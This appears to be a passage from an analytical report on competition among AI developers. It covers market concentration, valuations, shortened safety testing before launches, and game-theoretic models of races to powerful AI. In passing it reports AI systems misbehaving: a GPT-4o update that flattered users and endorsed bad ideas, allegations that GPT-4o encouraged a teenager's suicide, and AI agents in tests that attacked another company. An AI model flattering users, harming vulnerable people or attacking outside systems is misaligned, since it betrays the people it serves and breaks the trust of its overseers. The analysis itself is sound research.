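The turnover so far would matter less if the market were bound to end up with one company. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Railways are the usual example, because a second track costs as much as the first. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has similar features. Training a leading model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap, so the company with the most customers can spread the cost of training most thinly.

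Goldstein and Salib answer that the cost of training has to be compared with the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI in 2025 are $1 billion for training a model, $5 billion for running it and more than $10 billion in revenue. If two companies trained such a model and shared the users equally, the total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion. One company could still serve everyone for less, so on these figures the market fits the definition of a natural monopoly. But each company would spend $3.5 billion and take in at least $5 billion, so both could profit comfortably unless competition forced prices down a long way.

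Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an even larger saving, training a stronger model than GPT-4 for just over $5 million when GPT-4 had cost over $100 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's methods.

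The $1 billion for training is a speculative figure, and a single training run is a small part of what it takes to compete. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and the buildings and equipment that support it. Much of that spending will go toward serving customers and would grow with their number, so it isn't a fixed cost like a railway track. But a newcomer trying to match the leaders would still need contracts on a comparable scale long before it had customers to pay for them.

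The best reply to Goldstein and Salib concerns a case they set aside in a footnote, in which one company owns several stages of the business. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) examines the whole supply chain and finds concentration both within and across its stages. Sitaraman, writing for the LPE Project, divides the chain into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company can face fierce competition in models and still control something that every competitor needs. According to *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, it could use that control to refuse to supply rivals, insist on exclusive contracts or tie its own AI to a product that people already have to use.

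Goldstein and Salib think the effects of such ownership are hard to predict. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, which gives the chip maker Nvidia more competition. They also point out that in 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

On present evidence, they are right about models, where several companies have held the lead and competitors with cheap models are close behind. Their critics may be right about the industry as a whole. But a monopoly built on chips, cloud computing or phones would benefit the companies that already own those things, so it gives a chatbot maker little reason to hurry its next release.

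### What investors are paying for

OpenAI's early success helped it raise money. In February 2026 it announced a $110 billion funding round, with investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. But Anthropic, a later entrant, also raised $30 billion that month. By late October Anthropic had raised $141 billion in all and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November it sold another $81.3 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and $26 billion of shares to a group of technology companies.

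OpenAI therefore has no lasting lead over Anthropic in access to capital, but both have a large advantage over anyone starting now. Slowing down would also be expensive for a company with bills this size. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within a year, slightly more than it would earn in that time at its third-quarter rate. Its savings would cover the payments for a while, but not for the full length of the contracts.

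Investors are paying mostly for what they expect. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion (counting shares that employees and others can still claim), or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, even though it had made an operating loss that quarter. Its valuation also changed too much within a month to reflect only changes in its actual position among AI companies. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that some unnamed investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after Anthropic had shown them financial details. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50, which put the company back above $2 trillion.

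Results still matter because investors use them to judge what comes next. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and its revenue for that half-year was 14 times that of a year earlier. Investors may also be counting on a future lead. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the plan works, a small lead in capability might grow instead of disappearing in seven weeks.

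High valuations can mean that investors expect either a single winner or a shared market. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, close to Anthropic's valuation at its offer price. If the whole market will be worth $3 trillion, each company is worth $1.5 trillion today whether it has an even chance of taking all of it or is certain to get half. Valuations reveal which outcome investors expect only when one company pulls ahead. Its value should then soar and the other's collapse if the market is winner-take-all, but neither should move very much if the market is shared. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so the next time a rival releases a better model, the change in their price will show how much investors think the lead is worth.

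## Release decisions and testing time under pressure from rivals

A company that expects to have the best model for only about seven weeks has a strong reason not to spend many of them on testing. Launch dates are public, so anyone can work out how long a company took to respond to a rival's release, but the testing it skipped is harder to discover. A few internal documents have come out, but much of the evidence comes from anonymous employees, and some comes from people who are suing.

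| Rival's move | Launch | Days between | What the company reportedly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google's Bard, 21 March 2023 | 111 | Reviews of possible harms |
| Google's developer conference, 14 May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | −1 | Tests for catastrophic risks, to one week |
| Google's Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 23 | Work on other products |

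### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google could have released a chatbot first. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report from April 2023. Meta released a chatbot called Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT, but few people liked it, while ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said Blenderbot was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

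ChatGPT was released on 30 November, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. By 22 December, SiliconANGLE (2022) was relaying a report that Google saw ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine. Google then proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms. On 6 February, Google's chief executive announced Bard and opened it to selected testers (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the next day, and Mollman (2023) wrote that Microsoft's speed had caught Google off guard.

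The best evidence on Google's reviews is what their head, Jen Gennai, said at the time. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, reports that in December she told her staff a product might need only 80 or 85 percent on "fairness" to launch, not 99, though child safety still required 100. The Times reviewed a recording in which she said Google's top lawyer had told executives to fast-track AI projects.

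Accounts of what happened in March conflict. Two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard. Unnamed people told the Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether Bard launched, because it was an experiment. She also said she had "actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders made the launch decision. Both sides agree that reviewers found serious risks and that Google launched Bard anyway, but they disagree about whether Gennai's edits made it look safer than it was.

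Microsoft's haste had less to do with ChatGPT. Its chief executive had decided the previous summer that the technology was ready, and the company was already an investor in OpenAI. It also began breaking up one of its largest AI ethics teams in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. But in March 2023 a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote that it would be a "fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to launch wins in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". Microsoft released Bing's chatbot six weeks before Bard came out but did not win. In Graphite's 2026 figures, all assistants other than ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together get less than 7 percent of visits.

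Microsoft fixed one fault quickly. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, the company admitted that users could provoke Bing into strange replies in conversations of 15 or more questions. It soon limited conversations to five questions each. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as arguing that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". He has a point when a fault appears within days and does little damage.

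### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's conference. If it chose the date because of the conference, it was trying to preempt Google rather than respond to it.

Three unnamed sources told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date for GPT-4 Omni and that the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risk. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. In a report carried by Sun Journal, an unnamed member of the testing team confirmed that the tests took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but thought a week was enough. The team had done practice runs beforehand, according to Futurism, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners".

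Accounts of this episode often cite two former employees. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had left in February, so he can't have seen the final tests of GPT-4o. Outsiders could not judge the testing for themselves until 8 August, 87 days after the launch, when OpenAI published its results in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that staff had similar complaints about o1, the company's next major model.

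ChatGPT gained users quickly after GPT-4o's launch, though the model was only one reason for the growth. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and 400 million in February 2025. In April 2025, more than eleven months after the launch, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged him, and that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch before Google. In its answer to the court, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits over ChatGPT in November. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether any of the claims were true. The parents' account of the testing closely follows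 2024 press reports, so it adds little independent evidence unless the court obtains OpenAI's internal records.

Even if every allegation is true, more testing time might not have prevented the harm. A second week of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, would not have shown what months of conversation can do to a lonely teenager. OpenAI had quadrupled its audience before the first of these suits was filed, and the launch would have looked like a success after six months.

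### From months to days, and a second code red

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists this report alongside OpenAI's launch of its Deep Research tool that February, before it had published the tool's safety report. Nobody named a rival launch that prompted the change in testing time, so we can't measure how quickly OpenAI responded to one.

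OpenAI also narrowed its testing, announcing the same month that it would stop assessing models before release for their power to manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). This comes from the company's own published policy, which also allows it to relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and within two weeks OpenAI declared a "code red". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that a new model would come out the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. A company can't build such a model in that time, so it must have been well advanced when Gemini 3 came out. An OpenAI executive, Fidji Simo, said that the code red had helped but was not why the model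 came out that week. Altman's memo is good evidence that OpenAI moved people and attention from other projects to ChatGPT, but not that it skipped any safety tests.

In August 2026, unlike in 2024, OpenAI delayed its next flagship model, Astra, to strengthen its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It began releasing the model about four weeks later. This time, harm had appeared before the launch, when AI agents in OpenAI's own tests attacked another company. A senator was also demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition was at least as intense as in 2024, so rivals' speed alone can't explain how long a company tests its models.

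### Launch now or test first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the release decision as a game between two firms over two periods.

1. Each firm has an AI product that may be unsafe. It can launch now, or test the product privately and decide in the next period.
2. A safe product earns money in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a disaster as soon as it launches, and the firm pays damages and withdraws it.
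3. A firm that waits learns from its own test, which never fails a safe product but may pass an unsafe one. It also sees whether a rival's launch went wrong, which is more informative if the two products are similar.
4. If one firm launches a safe product early and the other follows, the early firm keeps more than half the market.

Suppose a safe product earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its maker 120 in damages, and either is equally likely. Launching untested then loses 10 on average in the first period. Suppose also that the test is perfect, so waiting one period removes all doubt, and that a firm that launches first keeps 80 percent of the market. (The numbers are invented, but the payoffs follow from the model.)

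| Choices in the first period | Payoff if the products' risks are unrelated | Payoff if the products are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 37.5 | 25 |
| This firm launches, its rival waits | 35 | 30 |
| This firm waits, its rival launches | 30 | 10 |
| Both firms launch | 32.5 | 20 |

If the risks are unrelated, there is a 25% chance that both products are safe and a 25% chance that only this firm's is. When both firms wait, each expects 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 37.5. A firm that launches alone loses 10 at first and then expects 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 100 = 45, for a net 35. It therefore prefers to wait if its rival waits. But if the rival launches, it prefers to launch too, because it gets 32.5 instead of 30. This is an assurance game, and Choi and his co-authors call the bad outcome, in which both launch, a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

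If the products are identical, the release decision becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because launching early is then better whatever the rival does. An early lead is worth something only if the rival's product is also safe, since otherwise there is no competitor to keep out. Making the products identical raises the chance that both are safe from 25 to 50 percent, which raises the value of the lead from 7.5 to 15, more than the 10 that a lone early launch loses.

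More generally, with a perfect test, launching early is the better choice whatever the rival does if

*d* × *s* × (*k* − ½) > *c*

Here *d* is the weight the firm gives to the second period, *s* is the chance that both products are safe, *k* is the early firm's market share, and *c* is the expected first-period loss from launching alone, as a fraction of one period's full profit. If the left side is between half of *c* and *c*, the firms are in the assurance game. If it is less than half of *c*, both wait. For example, with unrelated risks and a share of 60 percent, the left side is 0.025, a quarter of *c*, so both firms wait.

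### Waiting for a rival to go first

The danger can also make firms too slow for their own good. Suppose the products are still identical, but the test misses one unsafe product in ten and an early firm keeps only 55 percent of the market. Each firm can now learn more from its rival's launch than from its own test. If both launch, each gets 20. If both wait, each gets 19.3, because an unsafe product sometimes passes the test. If only one launches, it gets 17.5 and the firm that waits gets 22.5. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, but here the selfish choice is to wait. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both launched.

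Choi and his co-authors find that firms tend to move from racing to excessive waiting as the danger rises. In the version of their model where damages equal one period's profit and both periods count equally, a product with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe can set off a race only if an early firm can keep more than 75 percent of the market. This threshold leaves aside races driven only by the fear of missing out. Once the chance of an unsafe product passes about 73 percent, neither firm launches early, whether they compete or coordinate.

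Google had six weeks to watch Bing before releasing Bard, and the two products were similar enough for Google to learn from Bing's failures. Google also limited the number of exchanges in a conversation when it released Bard. It may have planned the limit anyway, but the model predicts that a follower can learn this kind of lesson without making the leader's mistakes itself.

GPT-4o fits the model less well, because the model assumes that harm appears at once and that the firm pays for it. If the harm takes a year to appear and the damages are uncertain, a firm may expect to profit in the first period even from a product that is quite likely to be unsafe. Both firms in the model then launch immediately, and would do so even if they could coordinate, regardless of the harm to users and others.

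Higher damages could restore the firms' reason to wait. The right amount in the model is the harm to society divided by (1 + *C*), where *C* is what customers gain for each unit of the firm's profit. If a disaster causes harm of 1,200 and customers gain three times as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay 300. Paying for the full harm would make it too cautious, since it doesn't collect its customers' share of the benefits. But even the right damages only align the two firms' joint interest with society's, and each may still profit from releasing before the other. Choi and his co-authors suggest weakening the first-mover advantage or making products less alike. They admit that governments have few ways to do either, and think that direct regulation may be necessary.

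### Why drug makers don't skip their trials

Askell and colleagues attribute drug companies' greater care to regulation, liability and market pressure, though they do not test this explanation. The approval requirement probably matters most. In the United States, a company has to show a regulator that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Skipping a trial doesn't get the drug to patients sooner, because the regulator can refuse to approve it. In the model's terms, no company can launch in the first period, so none has to fear that a rival will. Companies still race to finish the trials. The drawback is that patients who would benefit from a good drug also have to wait for it.

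American AI developers can release a chatbot without the kind of approval a new drug needs. A regulator would find it difficult to set the standard for such approval, because people use a chatbot for almost anything, while a drug trial measures a drug's effect on a particular disease. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't measure a system's risks may be too strict or too lenient.

Liability also works better for drugs than for AI. Lawyers can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, and courts have decades of experience with such cases. With AI it may be unclear who caused a harm, especially a diffuse one like a loss of trust in what people read online. The suits over GPT-4o concern identifiable people and one company's product, so they should be easier to decide than most AI cases. Large damages in those suits would give developers a reason to test for similar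 harms.

Customers push for safety only if they can recognise it. Patients can't judge a drug's safety by taking it once, but they and their doctors can rely on the regulator's decision and on published trials. Someone choosing a chatbot has much less to go on. Blenderbot's failure suggests that users notice the cost of caution, a dull conversation, more readily than its benefits. (LeCun was explaining why his own company's product had flopped, so he had a motive to blame the safety work.)

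### Can a faster test be as good?

OpenAI defended its shorter testing in 2025 by saying that automation had sped up the work, which could well be true. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of every 10,000. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations will miss the fault about nine times in ten. A program that holds 30,000 overnight will miss it only about one time in twenty, provided it can recognise a dangerous answer. For faults like this, a night of automated testing is better than weeks of work by hand. Companies can also do much of the work before the final week through practice runs on an early version, although they then have to check that the finished model behaves the same way.

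Automated tests are much less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to look for. Before the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI's standard test results looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, but a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later admitted that none of its release tests had measured flattery. Repeating those tests would not have revealed the problem, but a few more days to work out what was bothering the experts might have helped.

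Some harms also take time to develop, no matter who does the testing. In 2023, Microsoft's ethics team worried that people would become too dependent on Bing. Testing for this requires people to use the product for months, and faster computers can't shorten that. A company can release a product to a small group first and follow them, but that delays the full launch, and a rival may use that time to get ahead.

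The Choi model also gives a reason to doubt that more accurate tests will end a race. Its worst races occur even when the test is perfect, because each firm fears losing the market while it waits for the result. A more accurate test can even strengthen the fear of missing out, since a firm that trusts its own test has less to learn by letting a rival go first. Shortening the wait is more promising, because a firm gives up very little if a reliable test takes a day instead of a month.

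Building a safe test environment may still be slow. After the incidents of summer 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer called for "stronger, shared standards for how evaluation environments are built and secured". A developer that rushes this work may cause the kind of accident that testing is meant to prevent.

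## Models of a winner-take-all race to powerful AI

In the model by Choi and his co-authors, one firm's disaster leaves its rival free to carry on. Other models assume that the first team to build a sufficiently powerful AI wins for good, and that an accident would ruin the losers along with the winner. They predict that the winner takes large risks and that every team does worse than if all had been careful. These predictions depend heavily on the assumptions, some of which fit today's AI market badly.

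### Safety as a handicap

Much of the later work builds on a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016).

1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first and wins.
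4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The letter *e* stands for enmity, the share of the value that a team loses if a rival wins safely. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. Team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.7, and enmity is one half. If A chose total safety, B could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. B would prefer this, because winning would be worth almost 0.8 to it, while A's victory would be worth only 0.5. A therefore has to cut its safety until B no longer wants to undercut it. If A's safety is *s*, B must go below *s* − 0.2 to win, so winning is worth almost *s* − 0.2 to B, while letting A win is worth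 *s*/2. These values are equal when *s* is 0.4, so A chooses 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster.

For any lead Δ, the second team gains by undercutting only if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The winner's safety is therefore the smaller of Δ/*e* and 1.

The more capable team always wins, so cutting corners doesn't change the winner. If both teams chose total safety, A would still win, and the outcome would be worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 when they race.

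At an enmity of 1, the winner's safety equals its lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two teams' capabilities divide that range into three parts of equal average length. The lead is one of those parts, so mean safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams there are six parts, so mean safety falls to 1/6 and the chance of disaster rises to 83 percent. Before two teams learn their capabilities, each has an expected utility of 1/6, a third of the 1/2 it would have if both were fully careful.

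Halving enmity lowers the two-team risk from 67 to 42 percent. Doubling *µ* has the same effect, because precautions then slow a team less relative to the differences in capability between teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend favouring lines of research in which a team gains little by being careless, though they concede that this depends largely on the technology. They are more hopeful about reducing enmity through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects.

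### Sharing the prize

Enmity also falls if the winner has to share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the Armstrong model. The clause is a pledge by every firm to give a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes.

Suppose two firms with an enmity of 1 each pledge to donate half the prize if they win, and value a donated pound at 80 pence. Winning safely is then worth 0.9 to a firm (0.5 that it keeps and 0.4 from the donation), and a rival's safe win is worth 0.4 instead of nothing. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from 1 to 0.5. For capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 45 percent, and each firm's expected payoff more than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.36.

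The pledge works only if the firms care about the good causes. If they value donations at nothing, their enmity stays at 1 and they lose half the prize. The firms also have to believe that the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such powerful AI might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. They suggest a clause that takes effect only once all competitors have signed, to get every firm to join.

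### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

Armstrong and his co-authors also asked what happens if teams know less. In one case each team knows only its own capability, and in another it doesn't know even that. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability *µ* | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
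|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. In the first row, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, and winning is worth *s* to it. The cut also makes its AI one point more dangerous, which matters in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is one half. An ignorant team can't tell whether the race is close, so it never takes the extreme risks it would take if it knew that it was.

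A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous mainly when all the teams are weak. This becomes rare as *µ* grows. If capabilities are public, one close rival is enough to make the leader careless, and a close rival is more common than a field of weak teams. Public information is therefore worse in the second row. It is better in the third row, where capabilities are low and enmity is moderate, because a team that doesn't know its rival's position takes large risks even when it is well ahead.

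With private information, where each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also make the race safer. This never happens in the other two cases. When *µ* is 5 and enmity is one half, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because the most capable of five teams seldom has low capability.

The case against public information depends on an extreme assumption, that the slightest lead in score guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relax this assumption in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so that a small lead only improves a team's odds. With two competitors, they found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. In less predictable races public information is often safer, because competitors who discover that they are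 far apart put more into safety, and this outweighs the added danger when they discover that they are close.

Real AI developers know a good deal about their rivals because rankings are public, and the leading AI systems are often nearly level. In both models, such knowledge does the most harm when rivals are nearly tied. This is not a good reason for AI companies to keep more secrets. Armstrong and his co-authors warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their result also concerns knowledge of a rival's capability, whereas a developer deciding whether to slow down needs to know whether its rival is slowing down too.

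### Speed and safety from the same budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace the score with a budget. Each firm divides its budget between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. A seminar abstract by Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026), *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, describes an earlier version in which finishing times are random, so a slower firm can still win. The risk of disaster in that version depends on how much the winner put into speed relative to safety. A disaster severely harms every firm, and without one, the winner takes the prize.

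In an invented example of such a race, the prize is worth 100 and every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster. All firms have equal budgets, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed. If the winner spent 20 percent of its budget on speed and the rest on safety, the chance of disaster is 20 percent. The firms don't mind how long the race takes.

With two firms, each puts 20 percent into speed in equilibrium and has an expected payoff of 20. A firm that moves to 19 or 21 percent while its rival stays at 20 percent gets about 19.95. With *n* firms, the equilibrium share is (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1).

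| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Each firm's expected payoff | Its payoff if it quits and the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 5 | 28.6% | −14.3 | −28.6 |

The share rises with the number of firms because a firm's carelessness matters only if that firm wins. The extra danger from moving money out of safety matters half the time with two firms and one time in five with five. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita also describe opposing effects, since a firm among many has fewer resources and less influence on who wins. But in their equilibrium, adding firms increases both total speed and the danger.

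This holds even if the new firms bring no new resources. Suppose the whole industry has 100 engineers. Two firms with 50 each assign a total of 20 engineers to speed, while five firms with 20 each assign a total of between 28 and 29. With five firms, AGI therefore arrives sooner and fewer people have worked on making it safe.

A fixed pool is a reasonable assumption for experienced researchers, and perhaps for advanced chips in the short run. The assumption fits money less well, because much of what investors gave Anthropic might never have gone into AI if the company had not existed. New money of this kind would make AGI arrive even sooner, but it could also pay for safety work.

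### Racing at a loss

With five firms in the example, each has a 28.6 percent chance of losing 100 in a disaster. In the other 71.4 percent of cases, it wins the prize one time in five, which adds 14.3 to its expected payoff. The total is therefore 14.3 − 28.6 = −14.3, so every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI.

However, no firm gains by leaving. A firm that quits gives up its chance of the prize but is still exposed to a disaster caused by the other four, so its expected loss doubles to 28.6. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that if a disaster will hurt firms whether or not they take part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

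The critical market size is the number of firms at which the expected payoff reaches zero. If *n* firms compete and *x* is the chance of disaster, each firm expects (1 − *x*)/*n* of the prize and *x* times the loss. Adding firms shrinks each firm's expected share of the prize and raises *x*, but each firm still bears the whole loss if disaster strikes, so the expected payoff must eventually turn negative. In the example this happens above three firms, but that number comes from invented payoffs and is not an estimate for AI.

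Of the races considered so far, this one most clearly harms everyone in it. In the two-lab prisoner's dilemma, each lab still had an expected payoff of 30 when both raced, whereas here the five firms would pay to have the race cancelled.

The five firms would also benefit from a slower race. If all of them cut their spending on speed to 10 percent, each would expect to gain 8 instead of losing 14.3. If only one does so, the race becomes safer, but that firm's expected loss grows to 19.8, while each rival's shrinks to 10.7.

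Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think this could explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI, and why they ask for regulation. A rule that binds all firms would spare each of them the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. The explanation is plausible, but an executive might behave the same way because he believes his own company is much safer than its rivals, which can't be true in an equilibrium where all firms make the same choice. Others might want rules that burden smaller competitors. Warning and racing can be consistent in the model, but we can't infer from it what any executive believes.

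### Fewer firms, more money

If dividing resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous, mergers should make it safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances, and Armstrong and his co-authors also favour merging teams. In the example, going from five firms to two cuts the chance of disaster from 28.6 to 20 percent and turns each remaining firm's loss into a gain. But the example counts only the firms' payoffs. It leaves out what customers lose when competition weakens, and the question of whether one or two companies should control a technology this powerful.

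Limits on resources such as computing power are less straightforward. The full model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors finds that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that their effect on danger reverses at the critical market size. The example reproduces this if the firms are impatient. Suppose they discount the future at 10 percent a year, and a firm that put everything into speed would need ten years on average. Now give every firm ten times the resources:

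| Firms | Chance of disaster with the original resources | With ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% |

In the two-firm race, both firms expect to gain from AGI, so they want it soon. More resources shorten the wait, which lets them put a larger share into safety. In the five-firm race, the firms expect to lose from AGI, so each has some reason to delay it. More resources bring AGI so soon that a little delay is hardly worth having, and the firms shift towards speed. Restricting computing power would therefore make AGI less dangerous in the five-firm race but more dangerous in the two-firm race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

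The third proposal is a public AI project that puts safety before speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. The benefit claimed in the abstract is limited to some environments, and the patient version of the example shows why it may be small. If a public project with the same budget puts 5 percent into speed, the two private firms raise their share from 20 to 21 percent, and the chance of disaster falls only from 20 to 19.3 percent.

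### One finish line and one winner

Nobody knows whether AI development has a point at which one developer wins outright. In the chatbot market, companies that lost the lead have stayed in business. Losing one round to a rival harms a company only a little, which corresponds to low enmity in the Armstrong model. If enmity in that model falls from 1 to 0.1, the chance of disaster with two teams falls from 67 to about 10 percent.

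But over ten independent rounds at that risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 64 percent, almost as high as in the single winner-take-all race. This probably overstates the danger, because a team that expects more rounds has more to lose from a disaster and should be more careful. Replacing a single race with many rounds helps greatly if an accident in an early round is small enough to learn from, but much less if every round could end in the same catastrophe.

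A losing team may also have built a powerful and unsafe system. Emery and his co-authors found that, for plausible parameter values, the race becomes more dangerous the more its safety depends on the losers. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and each team can leave part of the safety work to the others. The original model, which treats the winner as the only source of danger, therefore looks too optimistic.

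### Safety that doesn't slow anyone down

In both models, taking precautions lowers a firm's chance of winning. If precautions don't slow teams down in the Armstrong model, every team chooses total safety, regardless of enmity or the number of rivals. If precautions slow teams only a tenth as much, the effect is the same as cutting enmity to a tenth, and the 67 percent risk falls to about 10 percent.

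Some safety work makes a developer's product better. Business customers, for example, want an AI that follows instructions reliably, and a developer that ignored this would lose sales. The models apply to safety work that only slows a developer down, such as weeks of testing for a disaster that may never happen. Faster tests would therefore weaken the models' bleakest predictions, even without any agreement between rivals.

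### A disaster that strikes everyone

In the model, firms race at a loss only if a disaster would hurt bystanders. If the loss of 100 in the five-firm example fell only on the winner, a firm could avoid all danger by quitting, so no firm would race at a negative expected value. The equilibrium chance of disaster would fall from 28.6 to 22.2 percent, and each firm would expect to gain about 11. This version has no critical market size.

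Economists' models differ on whether the prospect of a sufficiently terrible shared disaster would stop the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. If a rival is about to deploy, and deployment carries the same 30 percent risk of catastrophe whoever does it, waiting makes no one safer, so the decision depends only on the prize.

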